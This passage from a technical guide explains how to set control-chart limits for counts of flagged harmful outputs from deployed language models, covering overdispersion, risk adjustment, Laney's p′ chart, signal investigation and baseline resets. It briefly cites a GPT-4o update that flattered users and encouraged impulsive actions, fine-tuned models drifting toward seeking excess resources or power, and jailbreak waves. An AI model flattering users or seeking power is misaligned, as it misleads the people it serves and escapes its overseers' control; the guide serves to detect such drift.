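which is the baseline rate in the running example. Before the draw, this chance is the same for each of the 10,000 places in the batch. If the draws are independent and the mix stays the same, the count is exactly binomial and the usual limits apply.

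The number of risky requests in the batch will vary around 1,000, but the binomial variance already includes that variation. Wheeler's condition is therefore stricter than necessary for a random sample. Even the delivery chart would be valid if each month's shipments were independent draws from an unchanging mix of customers.

### A fixed prompt set

With a fixed prompt set, the number of risky prompts cannot vary, so the count varies less than the binomial distribution predicts. If prompt i has probability p_i of producing a flag and the average is p̄, the variance of the count is

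np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)²

The variance is greatest when all the probabilities are equal. A prompt that always or never produces a flag adds nothing to the variance. If six prompts always produced a flag and the rest never did, the count would be 6 in every batch. Nedelman and Wallenius (1986), in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, note that many authors have called it surprising that unequal risks reduce the variance, since they would seem to increase it.

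If 990 of 1,000 prompts each have a flag probability of 0.001 and the other 10 each have a probability of 0.5, the expected count is 5.99. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.44, but the true value is 1.87. The three-sigma trigger is 14 flags with the binomial figure and 12 with the true one.

| Trigger | Average batches between false alarms | Average batches to detect a 1.5-fold rise |
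|---|---|---|
| 14 (binomial limits) | 11,400 | 24 |
| 12 (correct limits) | 420 | 6 |

The rise in the table comes from the 990 safer prompts, whose probability of a flagged output goes from 0.001 to 0.004. An operator using the binomial limits would take four times as long to notice the rise.

To set better limits, the operator can run the whole set many times during the baseline period, estimate p_i for each prompt, and add up p_i(1 − p_i) to get the variance. With r runs, this sum is slightly too small on average, so the operator should multiply it by r/(r − 1).

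The correction matters only if some prompts have a high chance of producing a flag. If a fixed set contained 9,000 of the ordinary requests described above and 1,000 of the risky ones, the variance would be 5.97 instead of 6.00. Prompt sets made from known jailbreaks are much more likely to need the correction.

### A mix that shifts between batches

Live traffic can have the opposite problem. During an election, more users may ask for abusive jokes about politicians, so the flag rate rises for a few days and then falls again. Let P be the underlying flag rate on a given day, with mean p̄ and variance Var(P). The variance of the count is then

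np̄(1 − p̄) + n(n − 1)Var(P)

The first part grows in proportion to the batch size, but the second grows with its square. With large batches, the chart therefore detects changes in the underlying rate that chance variation would obscure in small ones.

Suppose the underlying rate has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, so that it is usually between 48 and 72 per 100,000. Suppose also that the daily rates are independent from day to day and follow a gamma distribution, a common model for quantities that cannot be negative. The table compares this case with a steady rate, using ordinary three-sigma limits.

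| Batch size | Expected count | Standard deviation, steady rate | Standard deviation, varying rate | Batches between signals, steady rate | Batches between signals, varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 43 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 276 | 111 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 394 | 10 |

With batches of 100,000, the count falls outside the control limits about 10% of the time, even though nothing unusual has happened. With batches of 10,000, the chart also signals too often, but raising the trigger from 14 to 15 restores an interval of about 230 batches between signals.

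When flags are rare, the variance of the count is about 1 + μc² times the binomial variance, where μ is the expected count and c is the standard deviation of the rate as a fraction of its mean. It is about twice the binomial variance when the expected count is 1/c², which is 25 flags if c is 20%. An operator who plans to grade more responses per day can use this to estimate whether the binomial limits will still work.

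The same problem occurs in factories. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) describes a circuit-board plant that inspects 200,000 to 400,000 strips a day. Of 25 daily points, 23 fell outside the binomial limits, and the engineers found no cause for them.

### Variation within one of OpenAI's releases

Williams and colleagues compared weekly flag rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with less than half the median weekly sample. For the median category, flag rates varied more within one deployment than between successive models. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between models, so the largest changes tended to come with new models. Edits to the system prompt and other adjustments during a deployment confound the comparison.

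Chance also explains some of the variation. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of these deployments, which lasted between 4 and 14 weeks, so the samples averaged roughly 14,000 to 50,000 conversations a week. At a rate of 20 per 100,000, a category would produce only about 3 to 10 flags a week, so one week's rate could easily be double another's even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

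In the same study, the team isolated the effect of users' requests by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from GPT-5.4's own deployment, using the same replay software. Flag rates differed between the two sets by at most about 2.5-fold in any category. Rates in the rarest categories are imprecise, but this suggests that a few months' shift in what people ask can sometimes change a flag rate as much as a new model does.

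### Testing the baseline for overdispersion

An operator can test for extra variation by comparing the spread of the baseline counts with the binomial prediction. For m batches with counts X_i and average X̄, the statistic is

D = Σ(X_i − X̄)² / (X̄(1 − p̄))

If the counts are binomial, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 batches, D should exceed 30.1 only 5% of the time. A value that high means the variance of the counts is at least 1.6 times the binomial variance.

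Some users apply a looser rule. *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model*, which compares intensive care units in Japan, divides a similar sum by the number of units and treats any result above 1 as overdispersion. With 20 baseline batches, this rule would wrongly find overdispersion in an unchanged binomial process about 40% of the time. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a study of how hospitals choose intravenous fluids, changed its charts only after the ratio of observed to expected variation exceeded its upper 95% confidence limit. This stricter rule is better for an operator with a short baseline.

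Even a correct test can easily miss moderate variation when flags are rare. If the underlying rate varies by 20%, 20 batches of 10,000 would reveal it only about one time in five, and 100 batches about half the time. The larger baseline suggested earlier, with 50,000 responses from each of 28 days, would reveal it about nine times in ten. The operator can then estimate the variance of the underlying rate as

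Var(P) ≈ (s² − X̄(1 − p̄)) / (n(n − 1))

where s² is the sample variance of the counts and n is the size of the baseline batches. Putting the result into the earlier variance formula, with n = 10,000, gives the variance to expect in the daily monitoring batches.

A high D can also come from related outputs, such as several flags from one conversation, so the operator should run the test on batches with at most one response per user. A low D suggests a fixed prompt set or a fault that makes the counts vary too little, such as software mistakenly reusing stored verdicts.

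### Separate charts and fixed quotas

If the operator knows which requests are risky, it can give each type its own chart. In the example with two types, a daily batch of 1,000 risky requests has 5.1 expected flags and a trigger of 12. An increase in the share of risky requests doesn't change the expected count on this chart, because the batch always contains 1,000 of them. Ordinary requests are harder to monitor, since a batch would need 60,000 of them to reach 6 expected flags.

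The operator can also keep one chart and fix how many requests of each type go into the batch. With 1,000 risky and 9,000 ordinary requests every day, the expected count stays at 6 even if the mix of traffic changes. Using 5,000 of each raises the expected count to 26 for the same amount of grading. The trigger becomes 42, and the chart has about a 93% chance of detecting a doubling on the first day, compared with 32% for a random batch of 10,000.

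That is a large gain, but the operator has to freeze the classifier that sorts the requests as well as the grader. The count also no longer measures what users receive, because risky requests make up half the batch but only a tenth of the traffic.

### Limits adjusted to each batch's prompts

Hospitals have a similar problem, since a surgeon who takes sicker patients will have more deaths. *Risk-Adjusted Control Charts* (Sachlas, Bersimis and Psarakis, 2019) reviews 71 papers on charts that allow for this. In heart surgery, one method uses a score of each patient's characteristics to predict the chance of death with a surgeon of average skill. The chart then compares actual deaths with predicted ones.

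For flagged outputs, the operator would use the baseline period to estimate a probability p_i for each prompt, either from its type or from a statistical model such as logistic regression. The expected count for a new batch is the sum of these probabilities, and the limits are

Σp_i ± 3√(Σp_i(1 − p_i))

In the example with two types of request, a randomly drawn batch of 10,000 would have these triggers:

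| Risky requests in the batch | Expected flags | Signals at |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 14 |
| 1,500 | 8.5 | 18 |

Risk adjustment can reveal problems as well as remove false alarms. If 15 flags came from a batch with 1,500 risky requests, the ordinary chart would signal but the adjusted chart would not. The adjusted chart would signal at 11 flags if the batch had only 500 risky requests, while the ordinary chart would not.

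Moving limits make a chart harder to read. Sachlas and colleagues describe another method, which rescales the count and keeps the limits flat. The 15 flags from the riskier batch would become 15 × 6/8.5, or 10.6. However, rescaling also changes the variance, which would be about 4 on the day with 1,500 risky requests and about 10 on the day with 500. Flat binomial limits would therefore be too wide on the first day and too narrow on the second. This method suits traffic whose mix changes only slightly.

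The predictions should use the user's messages but not the model's earlier replies. If a new release starts to write abusive text early in a conversation, a risk score computed from the whole conversation will be higher for the next prompt. The expected count will then rise along with the harm, so the chart may not signal.

### Laney's p′ chart

Operators often can't identify what makes the rate vary. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, proposes measuring the extra variation from the data and widening the limits to match. The published version plots proportions, but the method works for counts too. Here are ten daily counts from batches of 100,000:

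55, 72, 86, 69, 46, 63, 52, 39, 46, 72

1. Calculate the average count, which is 60, and the binomial standard deviation, √(60 × 0.9994) = 7.74.
2. Standardise each count with z_i = (X_i − 60)/7.74. The first three values are −0.65, 1.55 and 3.36.
3. Find the size of the difference between each z and the one before it. These differences are called moving ranges, and their average here is 2.08.
4. Divide that average by 1.128 to get σ_z, which is 1.84. For independent, normally distributed values, the average difference between neighbours is 1.128 standard deviations.
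5. Set the limits at 60 ± 3 × 1.84 × 7.74, which gives 17.2 and 102.8.

The binomial chart signals at 84 or more flagged outputs, so it would have signalled on the third day. Laney's version signals at 103 or more, or at 17 or fewer. If the counts were binomial, σ_z would be close to 1 and Laney's limits would be almost the same as the binomial chart's.

Ten counts keep the arithmetic short, but a real baseline needs many more. With 20 batches from a steady process, σ_z has a standard error of about 0.2. In the running example, about one operator in six would get a σ_z of 0.8 or less by chance. A value of 0.8 lowers the trigger from 14 to 12 and gives a false alarm every 50 batches. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* reports that Laney recommends the method as a safe default. That recommendation seems wrong when flags are rare and the baseline is short. An operator who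 uses the method on a random sample of traffic should never let σ_z go below 1.

*A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* used simulations to measure how much the average run length differs between users who collect separate baselines. With samples of 300 and a failure rate of 5%, an ordinary chart needed about 1,000 baseline samples to bring the standard deviation of these averages below 10% of the intended average run length, while Laney's chart needed about 5,000.

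Other simulations in that study used samples of 30,000 with an average failure rate of 50 per 100,000, close to the running example. The ordinary chart gave more false alarms as the underlying rate became more variable. With Laney's chart, the interval between false alarms was close to the intended one or longer, so its limits were sometimes wider than necessary.

The multiplier σ_z also applies only to the batch size it was estimated from. With 20% variation in the underlying rate, σ_z is about 1.1 for batches of 10,000 and 1.8 for batches of 100,000, so an operator who changes the batch size has to estimate it again. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (Goedhart and Woodall, 2021) proposes a different method for samples of varying size. According to the 2023 study, that paper showed that Laney's limits are too wide for small samples and too narrow for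 large ones when the sizes differ a lot. An np-chart avoids this problem by keeping the batch size constant.

### The dispute over wider limits

Supporters argue that binomial limits are wrong when the underlying rate varies naturally. Laney gives the example that "some days it's hot and some days it's cold", and quotes Wheeler's question, "Why assume the variation when you can measure it?" Minitab, which sells statistical software, compares a chart of very large samples to a test powerful enough to distinguish an average of 50.001 from 50.

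*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an example from English hospitals, where the share of emergency patients seen within four hours ranged only from 94.6% to 96.2% over 20 weeks. But with about 280,000 patients a week, the binomial limits lie just 0.12 percentage points either side of the average. Roughly three-quarters of the weeks fall outside those limits, and a manager would learn little from investigating them all.

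Critics reply that the binomial chart's signals on such data are correct, because the rate really did change. Wider limits allow for the change without explaining it. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* shows how many outliers a correction for overdispersion can remove. In data on 41 hospitals, the uncorrected chart identified several, while the corrected chart identified two, one doing worse than expected and one doing better. The correction may have removed false alarms or hidden real differences in care, and the chart cannot show which.

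Wider limits can also hide improvements. SigmaZone, another software company, gives an example in which four production lots had unusually few rejects. Widening the limits pushed the lower limit below zero, so the chart could no longer signal a low count. In the example with batches of 100,000, the lower limit falls from about 37 to 17. If the flag rate halved, the binomial chart would usually signal within a day or two, but Laney's would take about three weeks on average. A grader that had begun to miss half the violations could go unnoticed for that long.

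A lasting rise partway through the baseline can still put later points outside Laney's limits. The method uses differences between neighbouring batches, so the rise affects only one moving range. At a ball-mounting plant in the 2023 study, many of the first 20 lots fell outside the binomial limits, but none fell outside Laney's. When a later lot fell outside Laney's limits, engineers traced the problem to variation in the incoming material.

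Some people prefer an individuals chart, also called an XmR chart, which treats each count as an ordinary measurement and calculates its limits from the moving ranges. Wheeler (2011), in *What About p-Charts?*, calls it the only safe approach for anyone who can't judge whether a binomial model applies. The choice makes no practical difference for an np-chart because, as Laney points out, the two methods give the same limits when all the samples are the same size. In the worked example, successive counts differ by 16.1 on average, and dividing this by 1.128 gives the same standard deviation of 14.3.

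The individuals chart therefore shares the weaknesses of Laney's chart. One reader of Wheeler's column objected that its limits depend on the order of the data. Rearranging the values in one of Wheeler's examples could produce limits as wide as 1.5 to 9.2 or as narrow as 4.2 to 6.5. Others answered that order is the reason for plotting data over time. That is fair, but if days with high values tend to follow one another, the moving ranges will be small and the limits too narrow.

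Another comment on the column describes how binomial limits can help even when they don't set the trigger. A factory's reported defect rate stayed between 8% and 10%, although the binomial limits for its sample size were 4% and 15%. The data varied too little to be genuine. The head inspector had been falsifying the data because people believed management would close the plant if the rate passed 10%. An individuals chart would have shown a stable process with narrow limits.

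The best approach for a deployed model is to explain as much of the variation as possible before widening the control limits. An operator that starts with Laney's limits may never learn, for example, that its flag rate doubles whenever someone edits the system prompt. The operator can first adjust for the type of request and the day of the week, then recalculate D. If the counts still vary too much and nobody can find out why, Laney's limits are a reasonable way to handle the remaining variation.

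### Riskier users or a riskier model

Whether a change in users' requests counts as noise depends on what the operator wants to know. Suppose the share of risky requests rises from 10% to 15% and the model responds to each type of request exactly as before. The overall flag rate rises from 60 to 85 per 100,000. A team deciding whether to roll back last week's release should ignore this rise, because the release did not cause it. But the chart should detect it for a team responsible for protecting users, because a product that sends a million responses a day now sends about 250 more flagged ones.

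The unadjusted chart is right for the second team and the risk-adjusted one for the first. Using only the unadjusted chart can also hide a decline in the model. If the share of risky requests fell to 5% just as a new release doubled the flag rate for both types of request, the expected count would rise only from 6 to 7. With a trigger of 14, the unadjusted chart would take about 78 days on average to signal. The adjusted chart would compare the count with the 3.5 flags expected at the old rates, and would signal after about 6 days.

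A change in the model can also change what users do. If a new release is easier to trick, people may hear about it and send more attempts. On a chart that adjusts for the number of attempts, the extra ones would count as a change in users, even though the new release caused them. The operator can limit this by fixing the risk estimates at their baseline values, so that the chart still signals if each attempt succeeds more often. The extra attempts would appear only on the unadjusted chart, which is a good reason to keep both.

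## Investigating a signal and deciding when to reset the limits

A signal shows that a count is unusually high but doesn't identify the cause. Suppose today's batch contains 15 flags, on a chart with an expected count of 6 and a trigger of 14. A count of 15 is about 81 times as likely if the flag rate has doubled as if it hasn't changed. Even so, an operator who thought a doubling had a 1% chance before seeing the count should now give it only about a 45% chance.

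The quickest way to test whether a signal is due to chance is to grade a fresh random sample from the same day. In 50,000 more responses, an unchanged process would produce 30 flags on average, and a doubled rate would produce 60. The probability of 45 or more flags is 0.6% if the rate is unchanged and 98% if it has doubled. The operator should exclude the original 15 flags from this count, because that batch was selected for being high. If the fresh sample has 32 flags, the operator can attribute the signal to chance and keep the current limits.

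If the fresh sample is also high, the operator can work through these checks in order:

1. Read the flagged outputs.
2. Rescore stored outputs with the current grader.
3. Look for one user or one copied prompt.
4. Compare the mix of requests with the baseline.
5. Check for changes to the model, system prompt, filters and servers.
6. Replay the same prompts on the earlier and current versions.

The order follows the "Pyramid Model of Investigation" used for hospitals in Queensland, which Mohammed and Stevens (2013) describe in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*. Investigators start with questions about the data and move towards the quality of care only if the earlier answers justify it. The early checks take little effort, and a fault in the measurement would make the later ones pointless. If the flagged outputs are dangerous, the operator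 can reverse the latest change before investigating, as long as it keeps a copy of the current version for the replay.

### Reading the flags and checking the grader

Suppose reviewers confirmed about five in six flags during the baseline period. If they confirm only 6 of today's 15, false flags have risen from about one a day to nine, which would happen by chance about once in 900,000 batches. Either the grader has changed or something new in the text is causing false flags. If they confirm 13 of the 15, the harm is real and the operator should look for its source. Reviewers who know about the alarm may judge more strictly, so the operator should mix the 15 outputs with flags from quiet days and remove the dates.

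The operator can test for grader drift by rescoring stored outputs. Suppose ten stored batches originally had 60 flags and now have 140. The grader has changed, so the operator restores the old version and regrades today's batch. If that batch then has 7 flags, close to the original average of 6, the model is not at fault and the investigation is over. If the ten stored batches instead still have about 60 flags when rescored, the grader scores old text as it did before, and any extra false flags must come from new material.

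### Finding where the flags come from

Next, the operator groups the 15 flags by user, conversation and prompt. Suppose nine come from copies of a jailbreak that first appeared yesterday. The other six match the expected count, so the model is probably responding to ordinary requests as before, and the operator needs to block the attack. In a product that sends a million responses a day, nine flags in a batch of 10,000 suggest about 900 responses like these a day. The limits should stay the same so that the chart can show whether the block works.

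The operator can also split the flags by product feature or setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example, in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions per response were almost 80 times as high with that setting as without it. In the running example, a segment with 2.5% of traffic and average risk would produce about one flag a week, so three in one day would be a strong lead.

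Even when flagged outputs are concentrated in one source, that source may not be the whole problem. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a training reward for the Nerdy personality, but the reward had also affected responses generated without that personality. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

If no single source stands out, the operator compares the batch's mix of requests with the usual mix. For example, a batch might contain 1,900 risky requests instead of the usual 1,000. At the flag rates used earlier, 510 per 100,000 for risky requests and 10 per 100,000 for ordinary ones, the expected count is 10.5 and the risk-adjusted trigger is 21. Fifteen flags are unremarkable for such a batch, so the signal came from a change in users' requests rather than a change in the model.

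The measure of the mix can be wrong too. Mohammed and Stevens examined an English hospital trust whose ratio of actual to expected deaths rose from 99 to 118 in a year. A value of 100 means deaths matched a statistical model's prediction. Most of the increase came from one of the trust's two hospitals. Actual deaths there were fairly stable, but expected deaths had fallen, as if the patients had become healthier. However, patients were staying longer, and staff were recording fewer secondary diagnoses for each admission. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that the change in record-keeping explained some of the increase, though they could not easily say how much.

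An operator with a risk-adjusted chart should plot the number of flags and the expected count separately. If the number of flags is steady but the expected count has dropped, the classifier that sorts the requests is the most likely cause of the signal.

### Checking what changed

If the mix is normal, the operator lists everything that changed since the last ordinary batches. A change's timing alone is weak evidence that it caused the signal, because a team that makes two changes a week will have made at least one in the three days before a false alarm about 58% of the time.

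Splitting the flags by server or version gives better evidence. Suppose 8 of the 15 flags come from a group of servers that handles a tenth of the traffic and should average 0.6 flags per batch. Then the fault probably lies with those servers, and the operator can take them out of service while the rest of the product keeps running.

Several changes can also overlap. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

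- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On March 26, it released a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour.
- On April 16, it added limits on the length of replies to the system prompt.

The changes affected different traffic at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reversed the last change on April 20.

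The limits on reply length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the effect of these limits by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The bug was harder to find because a test that always started a new conversation would have missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. An operator who tests a suspected change should therefore use the public version of the product and recreate the conditions in which the flags occurred.

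### Replaying the same prompts

Replaying a random set of prompts on both versions requires a large sample when flags are rare. The operator would need about 39,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60 flags per 100,000 responses from 120.

It takes less work to replay only prompts that have already produced flags. Half should come from the current version's failures and half from the earlier version's. If the operator replayed only today's 15 flagged prompts, the current version would tend to look worse even if both versions had the same overall flag rate, because it had already failed on every one of those prompts.

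*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan, is a good example of how to design the test. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varied the share of the advice that was harmful, and measured how the models' behaviour changed on other subjects. One set of 30 questions, each worded in six ways, tested whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needed.

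Kaplan first compared pairs of samples from the same model. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance, the 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero.

Kaplan compared model versions by pairing their answers to identically worded questions. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest, so adding questions would improve the test more than improving the grader would. This may not hold for live traffic, because flags are far rarer there and grading errors could matter more. Kaplan's grader changed 1.5% of its verdicts on a second scoring, which would be about 150 verdicts in a batch of 10,000 outputs.

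Both versions should run on the same server, because Kaplan's results for an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. One difference of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position, so the scoring of ambiguous replies may have caused much of that difference.

For the batch of 15, the operator could replay 30 prompts and collect 20 responses to each from the current version and two sets of 20 from the earlier one. Suppose the earlier version fails 22% of the time in one set and 24% in the other, while the current version fails 41%. Kaplan's comparisons with 30 questions could usually detect differences of 3 to 11 points, so a gap of at least 17 points is strong evidence against the current version, and the operator should roll it back.

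If the current version fails 23% of the time, the operator should record how large a difference the test could have missed. One of Kaplan's comparisons found no drift, but the data were still consistent with a change of up to about 3 points in either direction.

The replay may also fail to reproduce the rise. Williams and colleagues checked for this by replaying a model on conversations from its own deployment and comparing the replay's flag rate with the real one. A gap shows that the replay software does not match the live product. If both versions look normal in the replay but live traffic still has twice the usual number of flags, the operator should check the filters, tools and servers that the replay left out.

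### Drift that reasoning can hide

The result of a replay can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with or without reasoning first. The table shows how the share of acceptable answers changed, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
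|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75% harmful data, the model seemed unchanged when it reasoned before answering but was much worse when it did not. In a separate experiment, a few sentences of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift. The model did not appear to be hiding bad intentions, because its reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers. Kaplan studied small, deliberately altered models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial product.

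A monitor that samples only responses written with reasoning could therefore stay within its limits while users who turn reasoning off get much worse answers. Mixing both settings in one batch does not help much if one of them is rare. If a tenth of responses come without reasoning and their flag rate triples from 60 to 180 per 100,000, the expected count in a mixed daily batch of 10,000 rises only from 6 to 7.2. The chart then takes about two months on average to signal. With a separate daily batch of 10,000 responses without reasoning, it would signal in just over a day on average.

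The same effect can mislead an operator who has just changed the reasoning setting, as Anthropic did in March 2026. If flags rise the next day, restoring the old setting may bring the count down, but the model may have changed weeks earlier and still be worse than the previous version. The operator should replay the same prompts through both model versions at both settings.

### Judging whether a fix worked

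A normal count after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. *Prevention of inadvertent perioperative hypothermia as a quality indicator in anesthesia* charts how many surgical patients became too cold. The rate reached 32.4% in one quarter of 2019, then fell to 4.2% in the next after a refresher session for staff. The session may have helped, but a more ordinary result usually follows an extreme one even without a fix.

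In the running example, if a fix for a doubled flag rate had no effect, the next day's count would still stay below the trigger about two times in three, and the fix would seem to have worked. Grading another 50,000 responses would give a clearer answer on that first day.

### Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the model overlook the most probable next word.

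Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. An operator who plans to read flagged outputs should therefore arrange permission before the first signal.

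A count of harmful responses would probably not have shown these faults, because Anthropic reports that answers got worse, not that they became more harmful. Even a count of poor answers might have missed the routing fault at first. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall flag rate would double only if misrouted responses were about 126 times as likely to be flagged as others. With 16% affected, they would need to be only about 7 times as likely, but the 16% figure was for a single hour, and a daily batch would have diluted it.

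A flag for unexpected characters would have been a good way to detect the second fault, since such characters should almost never appear in an English conversation. Anthropic later added tests for them to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

The choice of flag mattered in another case from 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. A chart of sycophantic answers could have signalled over the weekend if a grader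 and baseline had already been in place, whereas a chart of violations of existing policies might not have moved at all.

### False alarms from many charts

Covering more kinds of failure takes more charts, which adds to the false alarms. With 20 independent categories, each with 6 expected flags and a trigger of 14, the chance of at least one false alarm on any day is

1 − (1 − 1/276)^20 = 0.07

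so the operator gets a false alarm about every 14 days, or about 25 a year. If one response often counts in several categories, false alarms will tend to occur together, on fewer days.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *You've Changed*, where they compared many features of generated text to detect whether a model had changed. One of their remedies is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. The operator can also divide that chance unequally among the tests, or require a second sample before raising an alarm.

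| Method | Signals at | Days between false alarms on 20 charts | Average days to detect a doubling in one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 14 flags | 14 | 3.1 |
| Equal shares (Bonferroni) | 17 flags | 290 | 9.9 |
| Larger shares for three severe categories | 14 flags for those three, 17 for the rest | 72 | 3.1 or 9.9 |
| Second sample | 14 flags, then 45 or more in 50,000 new responses | 2,300 | 3.2 |

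The second sample is the best choice if the operator has enough stored traffic. It adds about 3,500 gradings a day on average and hardly delays detection. It cannot rule out a change in the grader, which would affect both samples, so the earlier checks are still needed.

Dima and colleagues also use Fisher's method, which combines the evidence from several independent tests. If P_i is the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed in category i, the statistic is

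Ψ = −2 × Σ ln P_i

With 20 charts, the Fisher's method statistic Ψ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. If every chart had 9 flags instead of the expected 6, Ψ would be about 75. That exceeds the threshold of 68, which gives one false alarm every 276 days on average, although no single chart would signal. A chart of all flags combined would also detect this rise, so Fisher's method is more useful when a few common categories dominate the total.

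Hospitals have dealt with far more charts. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes monthly alerts for 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at England's acute hospital trusts. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, staff assess each alert individually before sending it to the hospital. The system was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care. A team that gets many false alarms still has to investigate each alert properly.

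### When to set a new baseline

Some changes make the old limits meaningless, while others are exactly what the limits should detect.

| Event | What to do with the limits |
|---|---|
| New model release | Keep the old limits until someone approves the new flag rate, then collect a new baseline |
| New content policy | Regrade recent stable batches under the new policy and recalculate |
| New grader | Regrade the same batches with the new grader and recalculate |
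| Edit to the system prompt, filters or servers | Keep the limits unless the edit causes a lasting change that someone approves |
| Rise with no known cause | Keep the limits and the investigation open |

Resetting the limits automatically at each release would hide any harm the release caused. Suppose a new model raises the expected count from 6 to 10. The old chart will signal about once a week, and the operator must then fix the model or accept the higher rate. If the operator accepts it, they can estimate new limits by grading 30,000 responses a day for a week, which gives slightly more data than 20 ordinary batches. The person who approves the rate should compare it with a maximum that stays the same when the baseline changes.

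The operator should not introduce a new policy or grader on the same day as a new model. If both changes have to happen together, they could run the old grader alongside the new one for a few weeks to separate the effects of each change.

Health-care studies also divide their charts into periods. The hypothermia study calculated separate limits for 2014–2016 and 2017–2022, after an intervention had cut the average rate from 23.6% to 11.6%. *Quality teaches you how to use water*, a study of an Ethiopian programme to improve maternity care, drew a new centre line if the chart showed unusual variation or stayed unstable for 20 or more points. This rule is reasonable for describing an improvement programme but risky for monitoring harmful outputs, because with daily batches an unexplained rise could become the new baseline in three weeks.

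Some operators may prefer a moving baseline, which recalculates the limits from the most recent batches. In simulations of AI agents, Helm and colleagues found that limits from a fixed baseline kept signalling as the agents adapted to legitimate changes around them. Moving limits avoided those alarms but could adjust to a slow deterioration and miss it. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its reference value moves. Helm and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no monitoring method can entirely avoid this trade-off between false alarms and missed deterioration.

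A fixed baseline with documented resets is the safer choice for monitoring harmful outputs. It causes extra alarms, which take staff time, but investigators can use information missing from the counts, such as the change log and the replay, to decide whether a rise is legitimate.

Small increases in the baseline can add up even when each reset is documented. If an operator approves four successive increases of 20%, each for a good reason, the baseline flag rate more than doubles. The operator should therefore compare each proposed baseline with the first one as well as the latest. If the policy or grader has changed since the first baseline, the operator should regrade stored outputs from that period before making the comparison.
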